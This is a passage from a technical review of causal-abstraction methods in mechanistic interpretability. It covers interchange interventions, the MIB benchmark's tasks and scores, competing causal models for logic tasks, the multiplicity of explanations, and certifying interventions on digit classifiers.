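The multiple-choice questions test little knowledge, since the prompt contains the answer: "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", followed by four lettered colours. The SCM has two steps:

X = position of the correct option in the prompt

O = letter printed at position X in the prompt

Suppose the base lists pink last, as option D, while the source lists it third and uses the letters E, Z, F and L. Then X is 4 and O is D on the base, and X is 3 and O is F on the source. Copying X from the source should make the network answer C, the third letter in the base. Copying O should make it answer F, which is not an option in the base. Changing both the order and the letters therefore distinguishes two variables that would otherwise be easy to confuse.

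For adding two-digit numbers, the SCM is the method that children learn at school. Write x10 and x1 for the tens and ones digits of the first number, and y10 and y1 for those of the second:

carry = 1 if x1 + y1 ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

ones digit of the answer = remainder of (x1 + y1) after division by 10

leading digits of the answer = x10 + y10 + carry

Suppose the base prompt is 17 + 25 and the source prompt is 30 + 47. In the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the ones digit is 2, the carry is 1, the leading digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. In the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. Copying this carry into the base leaves the ones digit at 2 but changes the leading digit to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. If the chosen coordinates hold the carry, the network should therefore answer 32, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

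Half of the sources are random sums, and the other half always reverse the carry. Intervening on coordinates with no effect on the output would give the right answer for about half of the random sources and none of the others, a score of about 25 per cent.

### The published algorithm for indirect object identification

IOI has the most detailed published algorithm of any task in the benchmark. In "After Nick and John met for lunch, Nick offered a coin to", the subject is Nick and the correct completion is the indirect object, John. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this and assigned roles to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Subject-inhibition heads pass information about that name to name-mover heads, which then copy the other name to the output. Other heads act as backups for the name movers.

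Four subject-inhibition heads, in two neighbouring layers, carry two signals: which name is the subject, and whether it came first or second in the opening clause. *MIB* turns these into the variables S_name and S_position. The output is the network's score for the indirect object minus its score for the subject, before it converts scores to probabilities:

O = 0.069 + 2.018 p + 0.687 t

Here p is 1 if S_position matches the base prompt and −1 if it does not, and t is defined the same way for S_name. Without an intervention, both are 1 and O is 2.774, so the network favours John. The table shows the SCM's predictions for the base sentence above with three sources.

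| Source begins | Subject, position | Copy position | Copy name | Copy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After John and Nick …, Nick offered | Nick, second | −1.262 | 2.774 | −1.262 |
| After John and Nick …, John offered | John, first | 2.774 | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| After Nick and John …, John offered | John, second | −1.262 | 1.400 | −2.636 |

With the first source, copying the position gives 0.069 − 2.018 + 0.687 = −1.262, so the network's answer should switch to Nick. Copying only the name never switches the answer, because the position has about three times as much effect.

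The team estimated the numbers in this equation by swapping the outputs of all four heads in GPT-2 together and fitting a line to the results. Wang and colleagues had obtained 2.31 for position and 0.99 for name on their own sentences. The equation summarizes average responses, and the benchmark tests whether each method can find the two signals separately.

### Changing one fact about a city

A language model can recall several attributes of Paris, such as its country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a test of whether a method can change one such attribute without changing the others. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), an intervention might make a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. *SAEBench* averages two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the rest. *RAVEL* compared five families of methods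 on Llama2-7B, and DAS did best when trained for several such objectives at once.

*MIB* includes the part of RAVEL about cities. Its SCM looks up all three attributes of the city and then outputs the one that completes the prompt. If the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source prompt is about Tokyo, copying the continent from the source should change the answer to Asia, but copying the country should leave it as Europe. Half of the base prompts are about the attribute under test and half are about another. Whole-state patching replaces everything the network holds about the city at that point, so it tends to fail on the prompts whose answer should stay the same.

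The SCM has no arrow from country to continent, but a network might derive Paris's continent from its country. Changing the country from France to Japan inside such a network would also change the continent from Europe to Asia, and a method that had located the country representation perfectly would receive a lower score as a result.

### How the methods scored

The baselines other than whole-state patching and DAS learn a mask that selects, from an existing list, which coordinates to swap. The list can be the layer's neurons, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1 in the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

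| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100 (94) | 91 (77) | 65 (54) | 83 (75) | 64 (58) |
| Mask over neurons | 100 (86) | 73 (66) | 58 (47) | 80 (68) | 59 (53) |
| Mask over principal components | 99 (65) | 74 (53) | 56 (37) | 74 (62) | 54 (48) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 99 (80) | 65 (58) | 55 (38) | 72 (64) | 57 (50) |
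| Whole-state patching | 100 (77) | 68 (46) | 45 (35) | 62 (53) | 53 (47) |

DAS comes first or ties for first everywhere. The team does not find this surprising, because DAS is the only method here that uses the SCM to construct its coordinates. The result for sparse autoencoders is more informative, because researchers developed them to provide more meaningful units than neurons, yet masks over their features score no higher than masks over neurons in any column.

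The answer letter is a very weak test of the methods in the best layer. Copying the whole state late in the network also copies the answer, so any method that copies enough of the state will pass. The intermediate variable, the answer's position, distinguishes between the methods much better.

For IOI, the score is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs, so lower is better. DAS had an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping the outputs of whole heads. An average squared error of 2.08 means the prediction is typically off by 1.44, while copying a different name should shift the output by only 1.37. Much of the error probably comes from differences between sentences that the equation ignores, and these affect every method.

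Later entries have raised some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's two extensions of DAS, which add non-linear functions during training. On Llama, the simpler extension raised the score for country from 64 to 79 and for continent from 83 to 89. The other raised the score for answer position from 91 to 94. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports a method that constructs its coordinates without an SCM. It consistently beats earlier methods of this kind on the multiple-choice and city tasks, and is often competitive with supervised methods. Three other teams in the shared task entered the circuit track, where combining the rankings of several methods and discarding connections with unstable effects both worked well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since used that track to test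 a replacement for the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG.

### Two readings of a low score

The score of 65 for the carry is well above the 25 that inert coordinates would get, but about a third of the swaps still fail. *MIB* suggests that the networks may have no carry variable, or may have one in a form that the methods cannot find, such as a non-linear one. Every low score on a network that nobody designed is ambiguous in the same way. *Interpretability at Scale* adds that researchers can test only the SCMs they think of, so the right one may not be among them.

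A change between two versions of the benchmark shows how misleading a low score can be. In *MIB*'s first version, DAS scored 37 for the carry in Gemma's best layer, about the same as whole-state patching at 36. In the final version DAS scores 69 and whole-state patching 34. Gemma was the same network throughout, and the nearly constant whole-state score suggests that the test had not become much easier. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that Gemma has nothing like a carry would have drawn the conclusion too early. (Arad and colleagues still list 35 for DAS.)

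There is also evidence for the other explanation. The extension of DAS that did so well on countries left the score for the carry in Llama unchanged at exactly 65. The matching scores could mean that there is nothing more to find, although the two methods are closely related and may miss the same things. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *MIB*, have argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm. Some of those heuristics might depend on whether the ones digits add up to ten or more, even if no single variable records the carry for all sums. One would then expect a partial score, and it would be misleading to report the carry as either found or absent.

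### An algorithm that GPT-2 follows partway

The two explanations are easier to separate for IOI, because the published algorithm specifies which heads should carry each variable and the test requires no learned alignment. Senthil Kumar (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 in *Circuit Condensation*, which studies a method for making circuits smaller. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit still reproduces the original network's outputs. This training did not use the published algorithm.

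Senthil Kumar then swapped either the output of the name movers or the signal that the subject-inhibition heads send them, and counted how often the answer changed in the way the algorithm predicts. The test used 200 prompt pairs for each of three training runs. The middle column shows results for a circuit that was found in GPT-2 without changing its weights and is about as accurate as the condensed one.

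| Swapped | Unmodified GPT-2 | Circuit with original weights | Condensed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Subject-inhibition signal | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.930 |
| Signal from heads without a published role | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The first row confirms little more than that the name movers write the answer. Many different algorithms could end with the same heads copying the same name. The second row tests the part of the explanation about how GPT-2 chooses the name, and unmodified GPT-2 departs from that prediction in more than a third of cases. Agreement is still far above chance, since unrelated heads almost never produce the predicted change.

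Here the low score could result from the choice of connections, but not from a faulty search for coordinates, because there was no search. The swap covered the same connections in all three columns, and in the full network information about the subject may also reach the output by other routes. The middle column supports this explanation, since the score rises from 0.645 to 0.735 when the weights stay the same but everything outside the circuit is held at activations from another prompt. The published algorithm therefore seems to describe a real route through GPT-2, but not the only one. Condensation removes most of the other routes and raises the score to 0.930, but it also changes the network, so the better fit is not evidence that the original GPT-2 followed the algorithm.

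### Ranking methods by an approximate standard

An SCM does not have to be exactly right to rank methods. Suppose that a network responds as the carry algorithm predicts on 70 per cent of swaps even when researchers swap exactly the right coordinates. A faithful method can then score no more than 70 per cent, but a good search will still come closer to that limit than a poor one. *MIB* defends its scores in a similar way, since they measure how well one variable, rather than the entire SCM, matches the network. The *MIB* team believes that a method able to change the network's behaviour predictably will get credit even if the rest of the SCM is inaccurate. The team mostly chose SCMs supported by earlier work, but acknowledges that its approach assumes that the network contains the SCM, and that the networks may not contain these SCMs in exactly the form shown.

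This defence fails if a method can make the network do more than it does by itself. In the same example, another method might learn a swap that pushes the network towards the SCM's answers through a mechanism it never normally uses, and score 90. The leaderboard would place it above the method that had described the network correctly. *MIB* predicts that beating its baselines on the carry "will require genuine progress". Arad and colleagues are more cautious about their own winning methods. They warn that a sufficiently flexible alignment map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they ask for more controls. Their caution is justified, because the score alone does not show which of these has happened.

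The Alpaca study used rival SCMs as one such control. A high score for the carry would be stronger evidence if the same method, with the same freedom, got a low score for a different algorithm that also adds correctly. *MIB* specifies only one algorithm per task. Its circuit track includes a network with a known circuit, but its causal variable track has no network with a known carry. Adding one would show how well DAS scores when the variable is certainly present, and therefore how much of the gap between 65 and 100 could be due to the method.

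## Logic tasks that several causal models solve

Most tasks have more than one SCM that gets every answer right. Logic tasks show this clearly, because a formula can be rewritten as another that always has the same value. Take three inputs, o1, o2 and o3, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and a function that is true if o3 is true or if o1 and o2 both are. One SCM for this function, the o4 model, has a single inner variable:

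o4 = o1 and o2,  output = o4 or o3

Another, the p-q model, has two:

p = o1 or o3,  q = o2 or o3,  output = p and q

The two models give the same output on all eight inputs but not under all interchange interventions. Let the base be (1, 0, 0) and the source (0, 1, 0).

| | o4 model, swapping o4 | p-q model, swapping q |
|---|---|---|
| Inner variable on the base | 0 | 0 |
| Inner variable on the source | 0 | 1 |
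| Output before the swap | 0 | 0 |
| Output after the swap | 0 | 1 |

In the p-q model, p is already 1 on the base, so swapping in a q of 1 from the source makes the output true. These two swaps give different outputs in 20 of the 64 possible pairings of a base with a source.

### Which formula a trained network uses

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small on this function and studied how it computes the answer. Each input is a sequence of six tokens, t0 to t5. The variable o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ, o2 if t0 and t5 differ, and o3 if t1 and t3 are the same. Every prompt begins with five solved examples. The training set size is given as 20,000 in the paper's main text but 2,048 in its appendix. The network learned only from inputs and answers, which fit both formulas equally well, and reached 99.7 per cent accuracy.

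The team began with a deliberately simple SCM whose only variable is the answer, and used DAS to look for places in the network that carry it. The last position of the prompt fitted almost perfectly, as expected, because the network gives its answer there. An earlier position, in layer 7, had an IIA of about 0.78.

To find out what this earlier site carries, Li and colleagues swapped it between all pairs in a sample of correctly answered inputs. They linked two inputs if the swap gave the predicted answer in both directions, much as Geiger and colleagues had done with BERT. They searched for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs were linked, and found two, one in which o4 was always false and one in which it was always true.

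A site that carries o3 would produce exactly this split, with swaps failing only between the groups. When o4 is false, the answer equals o3, so swapping o3 has the same effect as swapping the answer. When o4 is true, the answer is true whatever o3 is.

The split is more informative than the score. If each of the three comparisons is true half the time, a site that carries o3 matches the crude SCM on 81 per cent of swaps. In a network that follows the p-q model, a site that carries q would match the crude SCM on 75 per cent. An IIA of 0.78 fits both about equally well, but the groups would differ in o4 in the first network and in p in the second.

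Li and colleagues then added o4 to the SCM and repeated the procedure. DAS found o4 almost perfectly at a later position in layer 7, and more weakly at a position in layer 5. When they grouped the inputs by swaps at the weaker site, o1 was always false in one group, which suggested splitting o4 into o1 and o2. This completed the hierarchy of the o4 model, from the three comparisons through o4 to the answer. Separate searches found o3 at the first site and o1 at the layer 5 site.

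The second split is weaker evidence than the first. Since o4 is false whenever o1 is, no swap inside that group should change the answer, so a site with no influence would also pass. The reported searches cover only o1 to o4, so they do not rule out that p or q would also fit somewhere in the network.

### Finding the inputs on which a model holds

The same procedure can show where a partly successful SCM fails. In an entity-binding task, Gemma-2-2B reads ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The SCM has one variable, the position of the relevant sentence, which the network uses to look up the name. If the source question is about the third sentence, copying the network's state from the source into the base should make it output the name in the base's third sentence.

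Whole-state patching in layer 15 linked only 24 per cent of the pairs. The group that fitted the SCM consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one, and excluded most questions about the middle six. Researchers had already found this pattern by checking each position by hand. A classifier that selected prompts by position gave a group with an IIA of 90 per cent. A classifier that used the features of a sparse autoencoder reached 98 per cent, although a classifier can also raise the IIA by selecting fewer prompts. Because most pairs in the group combine questions about different positions, a swap with no effect would give a far lower IIA.

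The result for factual recall is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used the city data from *RAVEL* and trained a version of DAS to find the coordinates in Llama-3.1 that encode only a city's language. On new examples the IIA was only 14.3 per cent. Grouping produced one set of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent, and a remainder with a very low IIA.

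The team concludes that the coordinates separate a few major languages but do not represent language in general. The results also fit an even less favourable reading. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer unchanged, so these groups would pass even if the swap did nothing. Geiger and colleagues had guarded against this in their study of BERT by requiring at least one swap in each group to change the answer.

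### Combining several causal models

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used groups of inputs to build a better SCM. They asked how to interpret a result in which 70 per cent of swaps succeed, since the SCM could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. They proposed using several SCMs, each for the inputs on which it holds.

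Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10, and tested seven SCMs on every layer. Three SCMs have an inner variable that copies one of the numbers, three have one that adds two of them, and the last has one that holds the whole sum. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate. By layer 11, only the SCM with the whole sum fitted. In between, every SCM except that one was partly right. Among the partial sums, X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only X is available to add when it processes Y.

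A combined SCM might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and compute the whole sum in one step otherwise. To group the inputs by SCM, Pîslar and colleagues rank them by how many swaps they pass under each SCM. They add inputs to a group as long as the average IIA stays above a chosen threshold, assign the largest group to its SCM, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

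The SCM that holds the whole sum has a perfect IIA in every layer because it does not specify how the network reaches the sum. Assigning every input to it would therefore give a perfect score. Pîslar and colleagues measure how informative a combination is by its strength, the share of inputs assigned to other SCMs. A higher threshold makes the description more faithful but usually reduces the number of inputs assigned to the informative SCMs.

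Combining SCMs can improve the trade-off between faithfulness and the share of inputs covered. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". It could work out the bracket first and then negate it, or use the equivalent form "X or not Y". When perfect faithfulness was required, single SCMs covered at most half of the 64 inputs, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, single SCMs covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

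These figures are less impressive than they look, because the base and the source always come from the same group. With two equal groups, half of all pairs go untested. A group with only one input always passes, so with enough groups any SCM that solves the task would look perfect. The groups are more informative if a simple rule identifies them in advance. Pîslar and colleagues' search produces lists of inputs, whereas Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the groups of inputs that were not used in the search.

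### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests if researchers could check all of them. They call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value.

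They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computes exclusive or with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The team searched it in both of the ways that researchers use on larger networks:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations.
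- Starting from algorithms, they wrote down formulas for exclusive or, tried to align the inner steps of each formula with sets of neurons, and kept the alignments with an IIA of 1.

One search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, more than 45,000 in all. The other search tried only two formulas, but both passed, with 159 perfect alignments in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits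 from 52 to 29, but the total number of readings rose.

A network for telling handwritten zeros from ones was too large for a full search. The search therefore covered only its last few layers, with three neurons in each hidden layer, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these could continue any circuit that works in the earlier layers.

### Where the multiplicity comes from

Some of these explanations survive only because the test is weak. In one circuit from the paper, two neurons g and h feed the output, and their values can be read as follows:

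| Inputs | g | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output gate could be "not g" or "h and not g". These differ only when g and h are both 0, which no input produces, so both count as valid readings. An interchange intervention would distinguish them. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), copying h from the source run into the base run makes both neurons 0, so "not g" gives 1 and "h and not g" gives 0. The circuit search did not include this test, which helps explain why it found so many more explanations than the search with IIA.

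Other models differ only in how they label their intermediate values. For another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found that four had perfect alignments. One of the four computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs true if both are true. Another computes "neither" and "both", and outputs true if both are false. Their alignments use the same neurons with true and false exchanged, so the two formulas predict the same output for every swap. Counting them as incompatible exaggerates the problem. The interventions also ruled out the other 52 formulas.

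A network can also contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce its behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which the evidence is too thin to choose between explanations. Its example has an input X and three equations:

A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B

If researchers test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0, then A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied.

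An interchange intervention can distinguish these circuits. With 0 as the base input and 1 as the source, copying A's value from the source run into the base run makes the network output 1. The circuit with B alone predicts 0, because A has no effect in it. Copying B instead rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both. More generally, adding interventions to a test can eliminate perfect explanations but never create new ones, though distinguishing all the candidates may take too many interventions to be practical.

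When Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms, they tested alignments with interchange interventions, and several alignments still passed. One possible reason is that they swapped only one variable at a time when measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### Choosing between explanations that pass

A common response is to prefer the simplest SCM. This would have picked the right formula for GPT-2, since the o4 model needs two logic gates and the p-q model needs three. But it does not distinguish between A and B in the network above, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

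Preferring the most detailed SCM works when one SCM is a coarser version of another. In the equality task, for example, the tree model includes everything in the model with Y1 alone, and its additional predictions proved correct. But the o4 and p-q models are competing models with a similar level of detail, so this preference doesn't decide between them. Always choosing the most detailed SCM would also mean choosing the network itself, which researchers wanted to simplify.

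A simpler causal model can also be more useful than a detailed one that fits the network better. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a network that follows the tree model except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as equal. An SCM that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. The plain tree model fits slightly worse, but it lets us describe the exception as an error and may better predict what the network will do with new objects.

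Another response is to restrict the alignment. Some restriction is necessary, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Researchers therefore often allow only rotations. Méloux and colleagues were stricter and aligned variables directly with neurons, but they still found several perfect alignments, so a restriction of this kind is not enough to make an explanation unique.

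*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing search algorithm recovers a causal abstraction under a stronger assumption. The low-level causal graph must have low rank, which roughly means that many variables play similar parts. This suits genes or neurons that work in groups, but the proof applies to a language model only if the model meets the assumption. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), two abstractions that merge the same low-level values differ only by a relabelling of their own values, as the two exclusive-or formulas do.

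Geiger, Harding and Icard propose judging an alignment by whether it carries over to new inputs. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by following the tree model, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up or down. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models behave on variants of a task, such as the price check with a different currency. This is a sensible test of whether an alignment has merely fitted its training examples. It is less useful for choosing between the o4 and p-q models, which agree on every input and differ only under intervention.

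### Several true descriptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues against looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists, for example, describe the same organism at several levels. The paper holds that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene for the purpose at hand. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

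This is persuasive for descriptions that differ in detail or in the inputs they cover. The tree model and the model with Y1 alone are both true of the same network. Two SCMs can also be true of different parts of a network, if one part carries o4 and another carries q. But if two SCMs assign different variables to the same site and predict different outputs for the same swap, at least one of them is wrong about that site, whatever purpose it serves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, but how well each explanation answers them is then a fact about the network.

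### Comparing explanations by equivalence class

The evidence best supports the more modest practice of testing rival explanations with interchange interventions and reporting all that remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this. For the network with two paths, researchers who had tested only circuits should report that either path is enough, rather than claim to have found the circuit. The practice also handles explanations that differ only in name, if researchers can recognise them.

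*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the two exclusive-or formulas with exchanged labels are equivalent. The o4 and p-q models are not, because someone could build a network that follows one but fails the swap tests for the other.

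Checking every possible network is impossible, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, without needing to know either interpretation:

1. Take two networks, and make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit. The variants should keep the original's interpretation.
2. Measure how similar two networks' activations are by how well a linear map turns one set into the other.
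3. Check whether a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat this many times in both directions. If the interpretations are equivalent, the variant should be closer only about half the time.

The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 when the variant is closer in exactly half of the comparisons and 0 when it always is.

The researchers tested the method on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

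Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one, shared across sizes, in Pythia. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in design and training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. The method can show that two networks probably share an interpretation without identifying the SCM.

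Studies of pretrained models disagree about how often different circuits amount to the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

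## Digit classifiers whose causal models agree on all observed images

The o4 and p-q models agree on every input, but some SCMs disagree on inputs that could easily exist yet never appear in the data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, by Sourena Khanzadeh and colleagues, constructs such a case and gives a procedure for choosing interventions that resolve the disagreement.

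Each image in the task shows three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, the image 7, 2, 9 has label 1 because the 7 selects the 9. Each digit also has a hue between 0 (green) and 1 (red). In every observed image, large digits have a hue of at least 0.75 and small ones a hue of at most 0.25.

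One SCM for the labels determines each digit's size from its shape. Another uses hue instead, classing a digit as large if its hue is 0.5 or more. Both give the same label to every observed image. The researchers trained ordinary image-recognition networks on up to 60,000 of these images, and the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either changing its hue or replacing it with a digit of the other size in the same hue. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26 per cent of the edits. The hue rule differs from the shape rule on 26.6 per cent of them, so the networks had in effect learned the hue rule.

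The figure is no higher because many edits leave the output of both rules unchanged. The rate of disagreement is easy to calculate in a simpler version of the task, with only pure red and pure green ink. Editing the selected digit always makes the two rules disagree, since it changes the size or the colour but not both. Editing the unselected digit never makes them disagree, and editing the pointer does so only when the left and right digits differ in size, which is about half the time. The average is (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2, and the predictions of networks trained on 60,000 red and green images differed from the shape-based labels on 50 per cent of single edits.

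Adding more images of the same kind did not help, but adding a few that broke the pattern did. For the version with continuous hues, the table gives the percentage of single-digit edits on which the networks contradicted the shape-based label.

| Training images | Hue always follows size | 1 digit in 100 has a random hue | 1 digit in 10 has a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 25.5 |
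| 3,000 | 26.3 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| 60,000 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 3.2 |

### A limit on what observation can establish

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. In *Position*, a paper on the evidence that interpretability claims need, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but using a magnet will.

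Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of anyone who only observes. Let V₀ be the set of SCMs that fit the observed data S perfectly. Let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which the SCMs P and P′ predict different outputs, and let L(S) be the SCM that a learner picks after seeing the data. Then

max over P* in V₀ of E[ R(L(S), P*) ] ≥ ½ × max over P, P′ in V₀ of R(P, P′)

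Among the SCMs that fit the data, consider the largest disagreement between any two about interventions. Whatever method the learner uses, its expected error is at least half that disagreement for at least one of these SCMs.

For the proof, suppose two SCMs produce the same observed data but disagree on half of all interventions. The learner then picks the same SCM whichever one is true. Where the two disagree, its choice can match at most one of them. Its error rates under the two possible truths therefore add up to at least 1/2, so one of them must be at least 1/4. In the red and green version, the bound is exactly 1/4 for single edits and 0.36 for up to two edits at once.

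The bound depends only on which kinds of image occur, not on how many images there are. It describes the worst case, so a learner who guesses that the network relies on shape may happen to be right, but no number of colour-matched images could confirm the guess.

### Choosing the next intervention

To find out what a particular network had learned, the team used networks with a known layout. Each digit goes through its own small network, which ends in a single unit. The pointer's unit then determines whether the output depends on the left digit's unit or the right one's. This layout fixes the causal graph but leaves open what makes each unit switch on.

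In the red and green version, the observed images show that a unit is off for small green digits and on for large red ones. They leave two cases open:

| The unit responds to | Small red digit | Large green digit |
|---|---|---|
| Size | off | on |
| Colour | on | off |
| Size and colour together | off | off |
| Either one | on | on |

With four possibilities for each of three digits, there are 4³ = 64 candidate SCMs. Interventional separation selection (ISS) narrows them down as follows:

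1. Keep every candidate that fits the observed data.
2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which at least two remaining candidates predict different outputs.
3. Run it on the network, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong output.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

Suppose each change to a digit's size or colour counts as 1 towards a limit of 2. Starting from a red 7, a green 2 and a red 9, the first four steps could go as follows for a network that relies on colour and one that relies on size.

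| Intervention | Output if colour matters | Output if size matters | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the 9 green | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Replace the 9 with a small red digit | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Turn the 7 green | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Replace the 7 with a small red digit | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The left digit is still untested because the original image never uses it. Testing it requires changing the pointer to select the left digit and changing the left digit itself at the same time. Turning the pointer green redirects it in the network that relies on colour, and replacing it with a small digit redirects it in the other network. Two such double changes leave a single candidate, after six interventions in all. No procedure can guarantee fewer, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of 64 candidates. With this limit and only image edits, ISS never needed more than six.

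### What the guarantee covers

If the true SCM is among the candidates at the start, the procedure never discards it, because it never makes a wrong prediction. When the procedure stops, all the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within the limit. The true SCM is one of them, so they are all correct about those interventions, including the ones that nobody ran. Researchers can check the stopping condition without knowing which SCM is true, because it depends only on the remaining candidates. More than one candidate may remain, since some can differ only on interventions beyond the limit and others, like some of the formulas for logic tasks, agree on every intervention.

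With continuous hues there are infinitely many candidates, each consisting of 72 numbers, and the data leave 69 of those numbers free or only loosely bounded. An optimisation program checks whether any permitted intervention could make two candidates differ by more than 0.05 in the predicted probability of a 1. Interventions are limited by the size of the change they make, with replacing a digit counted as a change of 1. With a limit of 0.5, ISS used an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 permitted interventions per image. To test the guarantee, the team also ran all the remaining permitted interventions. The true SCM was among the candidates for 96 per cent of images, and none of the 1,728 runs on those images ended in a false certificate.

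The average is low partly because the limit is narrow. A limit of 0.5 rules out replacing a digit or making a small green digit pure red. For networks trained on images where hue always followed size, the shape-based SCM, which is the wrong explanation, mispredicted only 6 per cent of the permitted interventions, compared with 32 per cent when the limit was 1. Certifying the wider range took an average of 37.6 interventions out of about 757.

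### When the true model is not among the candidates

The guarantee applies only if the true SCM is on the list. For the remaining 4 per cent of images it was not, because the candidates' bounds came from other people's handwriting and some digits fell outside them. Of the certificates issued for those images, 12 per cent were void, meaning at least one prediction within the limit was wrong.

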